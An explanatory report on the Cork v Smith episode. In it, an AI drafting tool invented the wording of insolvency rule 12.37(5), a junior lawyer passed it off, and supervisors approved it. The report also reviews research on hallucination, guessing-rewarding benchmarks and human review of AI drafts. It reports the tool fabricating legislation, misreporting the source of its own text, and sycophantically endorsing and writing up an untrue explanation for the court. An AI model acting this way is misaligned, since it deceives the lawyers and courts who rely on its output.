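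The invented text read like legislation, but its content was wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which they developed further in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models learn them well. An isolated fact, such as the birthday of someone little known, follows no pattern, so a model that has not memorised it can only guess. The drafting style of legislation is a pattern, but the subject of a particular paragraph is more like a birthday. Nobody could work out from the style of the 2016 Rules that rule 12.37(5) is about who may apply.

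The 2025 paper supports this with a proof that compares generating a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. If a pretrained model's probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones, the model will also generate false ones, at a rate at least roughly twice its rate of misjudgement. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

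Rarity may not fully explain the invented text, because rule 12.37 appears on the government's legislation website and in practitioners' textbooks. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle in the *Nature* article. Models have often invented references to books and academic papers, even though such works are mentioned in many places. They suggest that a neural network, the kind of system that underlies a language model, stores such details less reliably than a database. That seems to fit a numbered paragraph of a well-known set of rules better than rarity does.

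### Agreement, repetition and false memory

When Lawyer A asked "what about 12.37?", the tool replied that the lawyer was right to raise it, then invented a paragraph that made 12.37 the answer. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user "sycophancy". It probably comes in part from the ratings developers use in training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A model trained to earn high ratings can therefore learn to agree and to sound confident.

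In law, this can lead a model to accept a mistaken premise and build on it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on people who represent themselves in court, describes this as the most worrying and probably the most likely result of using AI. Lawyer A's question came during a search for a power to release liquidators, so it implied that rule 12.37 might contain one, though it stated nothing false. A clearer example came later, when Lawyer A described the invented text as a paraphrase of other provisions and the tool accepted this at once.

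One transcript is not enough to tell whether an answer came from sycophancy or ordinary prediction. When a conversation is about finding a power, a model is likely to produce an answer that finds one, whether or not it has been trained to please users. The tool also disagreed with Lawyer A on 14 April, when it rejected the claim that the first letter had not presented the words as a quotation.

Once the invented text was in the conversation, it was likely to reappear. With each new question, a chatbot normally feeds the model the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, so the model bases its next reply partly on any false passage already there. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in conversations of several turns and found more hallucinations in the later turns, as early errors carried forward. So the tool did not independently confirm the invented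 text when it repeated it on 30 March and said it was correct.

The tool's claim that the quotation came from "your own message" has a related cause. A model generates an explanation of where its words came from the same way it generates any other answer, with no record of which training documents contributed to a sentence. It can use the earlier conversation if that is still part of its input, but it can also misreport what was said. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a classification of the errors that legal AI systems make, classes such errors as memory hallucination, which covers "multi-turn forgetting and misremembering". The dependable record was the transcript stored by the firm's system, which Mullen used to trace the invented text to the tool.

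### How test scores reward guessing

Developers work hard to reduce hallucination after pretraining, but a model may still make up a rule when it could say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how the field scores its tests. They compare a model to a student who doesn't know an answer but should still guess, because the exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank.

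Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right. Under that marking scheme, a guess earns 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero. However small the chance of being right, a guess never scores less than "I don't know". Now suppose a wrong answer loses 3 points. The 60% chance of being wrong now takes away 1.8 points on average, so the guess averages −1.4 and the model would score better by saying "I don't know".

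In general, if the chance of being right is *p* and the penalty is *L*, a guess earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. That is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + 1), which for a penalty of 3 is 75%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* article.)

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | With a penalty of 1 | With a penalty of 3 |
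|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Most influential tests have no penalty for wrong answers. Of ten that the 2025 paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the other gave only partial credit. Such scoring can make a less reliable model look better. In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues report results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, it would average −2.10 per question to GPT-5-mini's −0.46.

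The same article shows how accuracy scores can discourage developers from fixing the problem. The researchers had each of four leading models answer every question twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, while the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of the total to about 14%. Most lawyers would accept that exchange, but the safer version would rank lower on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

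The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the causal claim is less certain, because showing that tests reward guessing does not show how much of a released model's hallucination they cause. There are also other explanations. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, whereas OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the proof counts any mismatch with the correct answer, including an abstention that states nothing false.

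Changing the marking scheme has had mixed results. The *Nature* researchers proposed telling models the penalty for a wrong answer in advance, and found that models abstained more as it rose. But with a stated penalty of 3, Kalai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites another study in which models abstained at nearly the same rate whatever the penalty. Developers can also build a penalty into training, but according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a model trained with one fixed penalty generally needs retraining or replacing when errors become more or less harmful. A general-purpose model has to handle both pub quizzes and letters to a court, where a wrong quotation does far more harm.

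### Were the warnings real signs of uncertainty?

The Pinsent Masons tool gave Lawyer A the invented text and advised him or her to check it. Marking that rewards only the right answer could encourage this combination, since a guess with a warning scores as well as a guess without one. The warnings may have reflected some internal measure of doubt, or been stock phrases that the tool attached to most quotations from legislation.

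Language models contain information about their own reliability. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites research in which larger models judged fairly accurately whether they had answered multiple-choice and true-or-false questions correctly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites evidence that a model's internal state contains extra information about its errors, and that in one model confidence helped determine whether it answered at all. But it reports that models tend to overstate their confidence in words. A model can therefore have a usable internal signal of doubt that its reply does not accurately reflect.

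The transcript partly supports both explanations. The warnings that Mullen quotes came with questions about the wording, where a model working from memory is most likely to make mistakes. But they mentioned only risks that apply to any statute, and Mullen quotes no warning with the tool's false account of section 173. This looks more like a general habit of recommending a check before filing than a specific doubt about rule 12.37(5), but a handful of extracts is too little evidence to be sure.

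Someone with access to the tool could test whether its warnings are informative by asking it for the exact words of a hundred rules and comparing how often it gave a warning with its correct and its incorrect answers. If the rates were the same, the warning would not indicate whether a particular answer was correct.

Another test would be to ask for rule 12.37(5) many times, in a new conversation each time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that doesn't know enough to answer a question may give incompatible answers to it. Repeating the question within one conversation is a much weaker test, for the reason already given. The tool did change its answer on 14 April, when it attributed the invented text to paragraph (8), which suggests that it had no stable knowledge of the rule.

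The developer could also examine the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated and any standing instructions to recommend checking, neither of which is in the judgment.

The warning was good advice here, even if it was standard wording. But in the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues suggest that in many uses it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer than to show it with a low-confidence label, especially to people who ignore such labels. A tool designed that way would have reported that it could not quote rule 12.37(5), and Lawyer A would have had no invented text to paste into an email.

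### How often legal tools get it wrong

Some widely quoted figures are now old. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2 on questions about US federal court cases. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) cites Stanford University's early test of commercial legal research tools, which found that they hallucinated more than 17% of the time. Studies published in 2026 cover later models, and several deal with legislation.

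The study closest to the error in the first letter is *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026). An annotator marked every mention of a law or precedent in the models' written answers as hallucinated or not. A quotation that contradicted the original counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate was 14.8% for laws and 66.9% for precedents. The combined rate varied by subject, reaching 41.4% for criminal procedure. The rate fell for every model when the researchers supplied the text of the law along with worked examples.

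In retrieval, a system fetches a source document and gives it to the model, so that the model need not answer from training alone. This helps, but the system can fetch the wrong document, and the model can misread the right one. The model can also guess when the search fails because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, the usual marking schemes reward guessing then too. The tool did this on 30 March, after reporting that its search had failed.

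In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) on legislation. They combined two search methods with four language models to make eight systems, and asked each system 317 questions, 149 about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained even one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

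The best system, which used GPT-5, hallucinated in 20.1% of its answers on the GDPR and 8.3% of those on the civil code. The worst rates, 48.3% and 45.8%, came from systems using a small Llama model. Switching GPT-5 to the other search method raised its rates to 36.2% and 22.0%.

An unsupported claim in these figures is not necessarily false, and a longer answer has more chances to contain one. The best system made about 18 claims in an average GDPR answer. Only 1.5% of those claims failed the test, but about one answer in five contained at least one that did. Das and colleagues also tested 142 questions drafted by hand and found high hallucination rates on those with a false premise. A question that assumes a power the law does not grant would have such a premise.

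*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of commercial products on statutes. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law across the US states, such as whether a state has a particular programme. The answer key came from tables that government lawyers compiled. Westlaw's AI survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool designed around the structure of statutes, scored 83%.

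Of the two commercial products, Lexis+ AI tended to miss provisions, finding only 29% of those in the answer key. Westlaw's tool tended to report laws that were not there, with 596 false positives. On one question it treated laws about deducting child support from benefits as authority for recovering overpaid food stamps. This resembles the mistake in the first letter, where the provisions were also real but did not grant the power in question.

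Members of the same Stanford research group had built STARA, which is a reason for some caution. The researchers also found that the government lawyers had missed many provisions, and correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison. They checked 47 of Westlaw's apparent false positives and found that only five were right, so a full correction would probably not have closed the gap. Westlaw also limits questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. The test covers a feature for surveying many states at once, and it measures wrong answers, not invented text.

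None of these tests involved a long conversation like Lawyer A's. Fan and colleagues came closer, with 950 conversations in law, medicine, academic research and computer programming. Of these, 250 began with a legal question. A second AI model generated the follow-up questions. Across all four fields, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of its claims without web search and about 30% with it.

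The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so these rates do not describe everyday use. An automated judge did the marking, and in a small check it agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The study's most relevant finding is that models often cite a real source for details it does not contain. The first letter contained the same kind of error, which cannot be caught by checking only that the source exists.

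Current models are better at declining to answer when they lack the information, at least when given an explicit way to do so. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, a biology paper, tested 57 models on about 200 made-up species names and allowed "NA" as an answer. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names, while the worst model rejected 8%. Lawyer A's question was harder in one respect, because rule 12.37(5) exists and the tool needed to detect that it lacked the content of a real provision.

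The models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. None of the studies tested whether a tool could quote an English statutory instrument word for word, so they don't measure how often tools fail at the task that went wrong at Pinsent Masons. Giving a model the real text makes that task much easier. When Lawyer A finally pasted in rule 12.37, the tool detected that the invented text was not there.

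According to *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), retrieving the relevant law remains difficult when the answer depends on exceptions or on which rule outranks another. The court's query about release was one such question. A tool that retrieved only rule 12.37 could quote it correctly and still argue that its catch-all paragraph allows the court to release a liquidator, because the tool would have missed the obstacle in section 173 of the Act.

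## How the false quotation passed two supervisors

On 20 March, the day the AI tool produced the invented text, Lawyer A emailed it to Samantha Poulton, the senior associate on the matter. Lawyer A told her that they had looked into the court's query and that rule 12.37 expressly let the court provide for release. Lawyer A then quoted the invented text in bold, without mentioning the AI tool or its advice to check the wording.

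Lawyer A wrote that they thought rule 12.37 was the answer but did not want to waste the court's time if Poulton disagreed. The email also said that the firm had included the release provision in its application notice. Poulton could have caught this error without opening the rules, because the notice, as Mullen points out, had only named rule 12.37 as the basis of the application.

Poulton did not look up the rule. Her earlier search for such a power had covered the Insolvency Act, but Lawyer A claimed to have found it in the 2016 Rules, so the email did not contradict anything she remembered reading. She asked Lawyer A on Microsoft Teams to draft a letter to the court and "set out the Rule you've found". Lawyer A agreed and added that Steven Cottee, the supervising partner, wanted to see the letter and an email to the client.

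### Two approvals in an hour

On 30 March Lawyer A had the tool draft both documents and sent them to Poulton and Cottee shortly after noon. Cottee replied at 1.10pm that they looked "good to go". He had played only a limited part in the application, and he said in evidence that he took the invented text at face value. At 2pm Poulton approved the email to the client and told Lawyer A that she was still checking the letter. Ten minutes later she wrote that the letter was "fine". She said in evidence that she had given it only a cursory review because Cottee had already checked it.

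Two experienced solicitors, Poulton and Cottee, approved the letter, but neither compared it with the legislation. Poulton relied on Cottee, who had not checked the quotation. Cottee accepted a passage that Poulton had already had for ten days, and the judgment does not record whether he assumed she had verified it.

The letter that Lawyer A sent at 2.51pm also lacked the quotation marks that had surrounded the invented text in the version the supervisors approved. Poulton said she did not know about the change. If either supervisor had noticed it, they would have had good reason to ask whether the words were really a quotation.

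The real rule 12.37(5) is a single sentence. The table lists the points at which someone who had the invented text could have stopped the letter by reading that sentence.

| When | Who could have looked | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Lawyer A | The invented text, with the tool's advice to check it | Emailed the text to Poulton |
| 20 March, on receiving the email | Poulton | The rule number and the invented text | Found it plausible and asked for a letter based on it |
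| 30 March, before the drafts went out | Lawyer A | The same text, ten days later | Asked the tool to draft the letter |
| 30 March, by 1.10pm | Cottee | The draft letter, with the text in quotation marks and italics | Approved it |
| 30 March, by 2.10pm | Poulton | The same draft and Cottee's approval | Gave it a cursory review and approved it |
| 30 March, 2.27pm to 2.42pm | Lawyer A | Four more warnings from the tool | Kept questioning the tool |
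| 30 March, 2.42pm to 2.51pm | Lawyer A | The tool's offer to redraft once Lawyer A had the verified text | Removed the quotation marks and sent the letter |

The entries for Lawyer A depend on Mullen's assumption that they never read the rule, on which he made no final finding.

### What the firm's AI policy required

Pinsent Masons already had a written policy on the use of AI. Clause 7.1 names hallucinations and describes them as output that looks believable but may be "highly inaccurate, outdated or entirely fabricated". It makes lawyers accountable for work they produce with AI and requires them to check the facts before relying on it. Under clause 7.2, an appropriately qualified person must check AI-assisted client work in the usual way. Mullen calls the version he quotes "current", and the firm's compliance officer had given the court the policy in force at the time, so the same wording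 probably applied in March.

Yet Poulton, who knew that the associate she was supervising sometimes used AI, said she had been unaware of hallucinations. The judgment does not record whether she had read the policy or taken the training it mentions, or what training Lawyer A had received. Mullen thought all three solicitors should have known the dangers. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that a New York State Bar Association committee questioned whether such "supervision-without-understanding" can work, but still told lawyers to vet their AI tools for reliability.

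The usual check should work even when a supervisor does not know that a junior has used AI, because comparing a false quotation with the legislation reveals the error whoever wrote it. This is a strength of clause 7.2, but only if the usual check includes looking at the source, which it did not on 30 March.

The clauses that Mullen quotes do not require lawyers to tell a supervisor about using AI, but he quotes only extracts, so the policy may have required it elsewhere. Goodman reported in the Law Gazette in June 2026 that most firms have an AI policy, which would normally require lawyers to tell the partner in charge when they use AI to prepare documents. Mullen thought that Lawyer A's supervision should have made clear, if it had not already done so, the need to check every reference the AI gives and to be candid with supervisors about having used it and about whether anyone has checked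 the output.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard has a rule of this kind. Michael Kennedy, its head of research and development, told Goodman that anyone who passes on work created with AI must say so, confirm that they have checked it and be able to provide the sources. The firm's own AI tool is not connected to the main legal databases. When a lawyer asks it a legal question, it replies that it lacks access to the information and directs them to a page of links to those databases. Unlike the disclosure rule, this safeguard does not depend on the junior lawyer obeying it.

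### The tools and the changes since

The firm was expanding its use of AI when the court's query arrived. Less than four weeks earlier, on 23 February 2026, Pinsent Masons (2026) had announced a rollout of Legora, a commercial AI product for legal research, drafting and review. The rollout would cover the corporate, commercial and property teams and bring the number of users to 1,000, with pilots to follow in all other practice groups. The firm also planned to train "AI Champions", from associates to partners, to teach their colleagues.

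Legal IT Insider's *Pinsent Masons selects Legora for corporate, commercial and property groups* adds that the Legora pilot began in November 2025, the firm had been an early user of Microsoft's Copilot, and it was running the same selection exercise with two other practice groups. No published account of *Cork v Smith* identifies the tool Lawyer A used, and the Legora announcement is not evidence of which it was.

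After the judge ordered an explanation, Poulton began a course to improve her understanding of AI. Cottee told the court that the firm was putting further safeguards in place, and a letter of 11 May from the partner who chairs its innovation board described them in some detail. Mullen had no doubt that the firm was taking the matter seriously, but he did not set out the safeguards in his judgment. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether, for example, the firm's staff must disclose AI use or have a second person check every quotation. In a statement published by Global Legal Post, the firm said only that it was strengthening its "processes and oversight".

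By 1 July the firm had also created the senior post of global chief knowledge and AI adoption officer. Robbie (2026) reported in *Pinsent Masons names first global chief knowledge and AI adoption officer* that the post had gone to Hayley Harris, who had led similar work at the law firm BCLP. Harris was to oversee the rollout of generative AI, while another director kept charge of day-to-day deployment. The firm said it wanted its investment in the technology to produce better results for clients. Robbie does not connect the appointment with *Cork v Smith*, and the stated reasons concern adoption more than checking, so there is little basis for counting the appointment among the remedial steps.

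### How well people check AI-drafted work

Clause 7.2 rests on the assumption that a qualified person who checks AI-assisted work will find its mistakes. Court rules in New York rest on the same assumption, and Williams, who works for the state's courts, argues that nobody has the evidence to support it. A lawyer deciding how far to rely on a tool needs to know how often it fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Williams found that studies of legal AI have measured how often particular tools fail, but not how often reviewers notice those failures.

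*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a 2025 study, provides some direct evidence on human review of AI drafts. Six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That is a good result for human review, but one invention is far too few to give a reliable catch rate.

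*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which AI drafted notes of clinic visits. Among the 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. These figures do not show how many errors the doctors missed, because an untouched note may have been accurate, but they suggest that some doctors put much more work into reviewing than others.

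Experience seems to help people catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had made up the suggestions and set a high error rate, so performance in practice could be quite different.

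*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI output, most of them involving wrong answers, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice no differently from students who saw no notice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, improving error detection in three kinds of task. A policy which warns that any output may be wrong resembles the general warnings, while a note telling lawyers that the tool cannot reliably quote legislation would be closer to the specific descriptions.

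Blanchard and colleagues also found that citing sources tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes checking easier, while an explanation can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Lawyer A's email to Poulton explained why a block transfer fell within rule 12.37 but, as Mullen quotes it, gave no link to the rule. Most of the studies measured only whether people relied on the answer in the end, not whether they had doubted it or tried to check it, so it is often unclear why a remedy worked.

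Encountering a fabricated citation may make people check more. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that those who reported encountering fabricated citations also reported checking more often. The evidence is preliminary and self-reported, and careful students may find more fabrications because they check more.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment that found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. A solicitor could respectably have answered the court's query of 20 March with "we have found no express power".

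This research applies more closely to Lawyer A than to the supervisors. The doctors knew they were dealing with a machine's output, and the radiologists believed they were. Poulton and Cottee thought they were reading a qualified colleague's research, and a warning about AI is little help to someone who does not know that AI is involved. None of the studies tested what happens when a second or third reader receives AI-generated text under a colleague's name.

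### Who was to blame?

In the City AM column *Pinsent Masons is not the only City law firm*, Ward-Brennan argues that the junior lawyer seems to be taking most of the blame and that it should pass to the senior associate and the partner. She points out that the client had instructed the partner. She also thinks that young lawyers, many of whom used AI in their studies, tend to believe it automatically and lack the skills to spot its errors. Her evidence for this claim about young lawyers is this one transcript, and Poulton's ignorance of hallucinations suggests that the older lawyers were not well prepared either.

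The formal consequences fell on the supervisors, Poulton and Cottee, whom Mullen publicly admonished by name along with the firm. He criticised Lawyer A more severely, though he acknowledged that criticism in a judgment "has little teeth" against someone who is anonymous. He called Lawyer A's conduct, as it appeared from the documents, "very troubling". He questioned whether Lawyer A could honestly have believed what the letters said, a doubt he did not have about Poulton and Cottee.

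Mullen treated the supervisors more gently mainly because they knew so little. On the evidence he had, Lawyer A did not tell them that the answer came from AI, that the tool had been unable to confirm the text, or why the quotation marks had gone. He thought the letter would probably not have gone out in that form had they known about the change and the reasons for it. He also accepted that they might have expected a qualified solicitor to quote a statute only after finding the words in an authoritative source. A firm could hardly function if partners had to repeat all their associates' research.

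Those points explain why the supervisors did not suspect AI, but they are a weaker excuse for not looking at the rule. A human researcher can also misread a paragraph or copy an out-of-date version, and reading the rule would catch either mistake. The quotation was also unusually important, because a specialist judge had written that he could find no express power and the firm's answer rested on one paragraph that supposedly contained it. Mullen concluded that both supervisors should have checked the text and that either could have prevented the letter by doing so. Cottee accepted that he should have checked it, and Poulton accepted that she had failed to supervise Lawyer A and check the drafts properly.

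Other commentators put more emphasis on the firm's role. Goodman calls the episode "a failure of governance, not technology". Mason (2026), in *New Law Journal*, contrasts it with earlier cases in which individuals used AI with little oversight, and describes a large multinational firm with money to invest in AI as the "guilty party". Mason goes further than the judge, who made no final findings. UK Human Rights Blog describes the case as one of delegation that ended with an AI system. The approvals fit that description because the partner and the senior associate relied on a junior colleague, who relied on the tool.

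Mullen noted that Poulton and Cottee remain accountable for the work of the lawyers they supervise. The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors, repeated in October 2026 that solicitors are accountable when they use AI, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*.

Ward-Brennan is right that the supervisors should share the blame, but the evidence does not support giving them most of it. Lawyer A had more chances to look up the rule than Poulton and Cottee combined, and was the only one of the three who had seen the tool's warnings. But Lawyer A was very junior, and the court has not heard what training the firm gave them or whether anyone had told them to disclose their use of AI. If nobody had, more of the responsibility would belong to the people who ran the pilot and supervised the work.

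## The second letter and its false explanation

The court office's email of 14 April, which Mullen reproduces, contained most of what Pinsent Masons needed to find the error. The office set out the real rule 12.37(5) in full, and asked where the quoted words came from and why the firm had claimed that a rule contained express powers when it did not. That afternoon, Lawyer A asked the tool to help draft the reply.

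### With and without the text of the rule

The tool first suggested that the firm had cited the wrong paragraph. It again relied on its "general legal knowledge", attributed the wording to rule 12.37(8) and drafted a letter telling the court that the express power did exist. The real rule 12.37(8) of *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016* only requires the application to include a schedule of the cases and the capacity in which the outgoing office-holder was appointed. The court had already ruled out a mistyped number in its email. The tool again advised Lawyer A to verify the paragraph.

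Lawyer A then pasted in the whole of rule 12.37 and told the tool to "use these provisions". The tool now reported that the wording did not appear in the rule, that the rule contained no express power of release, and that the error was therefore worse than a wrong paragraph number. It advised the firm to acknowledge this frankly and withdraw the claim. Its new draft did both, relied instead on the catch-all in rule 12.37(1)(e), and again offered to limit release to the administrations. The tool also suggested taking a barrister's advice on the court's power to release a liquidator. Nothing in the judgment indicates that the firm consulted one.

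The same tool gave both answers about the same passage on the same afternoon, but it had the text of the rule only for the second. It could evidently read legislation well enough to detect the false quotation once it had the rule to compare it with. This is a single comparison, and Lawyer A's instruction had also changed, but a controlled test suggests the same.

Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, asked two small language models 195 questions about Canadian federal statutes, with and without the text of the relevant Act, and then looked for each quotation in the Act. They could not trace 21.1% of the quotations from an unmodified model when it had the text, and 96.7% when it did not. For a version they had trained on legal questions, the figures were 19.5% and 83.2%. The unmodified model also produced more quotations without the text (184) than with it (57). Both models are far smaller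 than the leading ones, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial tool.

Larger models remember more legislation, but most still remember it badly. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, asked 32 models to recite German statutory provisions from memory and scored the overlap with the official wording out of 100. On the 100 provisions that German courts cite most often, Claude Opus 5 scored about 90, but 29 of the 32 models scored below 40. (Some low scores may reflect summaries, which the instructions allowed if a model could not reproduce the text.)

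Supplying the law helped legal reasoning less. When Zubaer and colleagues gave seven models the provisions cited in the reference solutions, the models' full legal opinions improved by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. The tool's work on 14 April was similarly uneven. With rule 12.37 in the conversation, it identified the false quotation at once, but its replacement argument relied on a catch-all provision that, in Mullen's view, gives the court no new powers.

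### From an admission to a "summary conclusion"

Lawyer A did not send the frank draft. They told the tool "we dont want to mislead" and asked it to turn the wording of paragraph (1)(e) into a request for the court to use its discretion. The next draft included an "unreserved apology". Lawyer A replied, "I don't think we should apologise – no", and the tool removed the apology. Mullen found this surprising and thought it raised questions about Lawyer A's judgment.

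Lawyer A next asked the tool to "build in why we referenced this provision", and suggested as the reason that the provision referred to replacement office-holders, who could include a liquidator. The tool replied "Good point". Its new draft said the firm had considered paragraph (5) relevant because the term "office-holder" covers liquidators as well as administrators.

The real paragraph (5) is about who may apply to replace an administrator, so it could not support this explanation. On the evidence before Mullen, the explanation was also untrue, because nobody had considered paragraph (5) on that basis when preparing the first letter. In his words, "An AI had been asked and its answer was wrong."

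Around this time Samantha Poulton, the senior associate, discussed the reply with Lawyer A on Teams. She asked where the text had come from and said that if it was a summary, the letter needed to say so. Lawyer A confirmed that it was a summary and said this was why they had not put it in quotation marks. But the text was in quotation marks in the draft that Poulton approved on 30 March.

Poulton seems to have assumed that the passage was based on considered research. She replied that the letter should call it a "summary conclusion drawn from X Y and Z", say that the firm had not meant to quote the legislation, and apologise for the confusion. X, Y and Z stood for the provisions that Lawyer A had supposedly read. Lawyer A pasted her message into the tool word for word, and the tool generated possible provisions for X, Y and Z. The Law Gazette noted that the apology also went back into the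 letter through the tool.

Lawyer A did the same with Poulton's next message. Poulton had written that they needed to answer the judge's questions, "not just gloss around them", and to explain how they had reached the conclusion, with all the relevant paragraph numbers, even if the letter became quite long. Lawyer A added a question about whether there was anything relevant the tool could "draw on". Poulton's advice would have been sensible if Lawyer A had done the research, but here the request for a fuller explanation produced a more detailed false one.

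Language models are poor at rejecting this kind of request. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that they tend to adopt an unsupported premise only when it is useful for the task. Poulton's premise was very useful, since it supplied the outline of the paragraph the tool had to write. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that models judge false claims less accurately the more firmly a question takes them for granted. The tool's error is arguably harder to excuse than those in the first study, whose test questions contained no fact that contradicted the premise, because Lawyer A had given the tool the real rule that afternoon and it had already concluded that the invented text was not there.

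### Where the tool objected

The draft that became the second letter came with a warning from the tool that the explanation of how the wording arose was the most important section, and that the firm should make sure it "accurately reflects the internal drafting process" or change it. Of the people working on the letter, only Lawyer A knew enough to check this.

Lawyer A objected to a different point, the draft's description of the text as "quoted". They told the tool that the firm had not presented the text as a quotation and asked it to reword the passage. The tool disagreed, pointing out that "which provides as follows" presented the words as the text of the rule even without inverted commas, and that this was the court's complaint.

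But its next draft gave Lawyer A most of what they wanted. It accepted that the phrase had had that effect, but added that the wording "was not intended as a direct quotation". Mullen struggled to see how Lawyer A could have believed that the firm had not presented the wording as a quotation.

A similar drift appears in tests of long conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models for sycophancy and found that 94% of the failures it cited came after the first reply. Telling the models to put accuracy first reduced the problem. Seven of the eight then became worse at giving users warranted support, but a law firm could probably accept that trade-off.

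Sycophancy only partly explains this, because a drafting tool is supposed to change a letter when a lawyer tells it to, and removing an apology is an ordinary edit. Replying "Good point" is harder to defend, because the tool endorsed a reason it had no evidence for and then wrote it up as what the firm had been thinking two weeks earlier.

Lawyer A then asked the tool for a closing apology, made their own revisions and had it check for typing errors. They also asked whether the draft order covered the handling of ongoing proceedings, the second example in the invented text. The tool confirmed that it did not.

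### What the court received

Poulton approved the letter. This time she looked up the provisions it cited, and she was confused about why the firm had referred to paragraph (5). But she thought it was all a misunderstanding and was intent on explaining it to the court urgently, although the court's email, as Mullen quotes it, set no deadline. She checked that the provisions were accurate but did not check whether they had really led Lawyer A to the invented text. Nobody sent the letter to the partner, Steven Cottee, for approval, and Poulton accepts that she should have taken the matter to him first.

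In its second letter, the firm admitted that the words were not in the 2016 Rules, stopped claiming an express power and asked the court to exercise a discretion instead. The letter was much less accurate about how the first one came to be written, and it did not mention AI. Legal Cheek's description of the firm as having "doubled down" is therefore only half right.

| What the second letter claimed | What the evidence showed |
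|---|---|
| The firm had not intended the wording as a direct quotation. | Lawyer A had asked the tool for the exact wording, and the draft that both supervisors approved had it in quotation marks. |
| The wording was a summary conclusion from reading rule 12.37. | The tool generated it on 20 March from "general legal knowledge". Lawyer A did not paste in the full rule until 14 April. |
| The conclusion came in particular from the catch-all in paragraph (1)(e). | The first letter did not mention paragraph (1)(e). |
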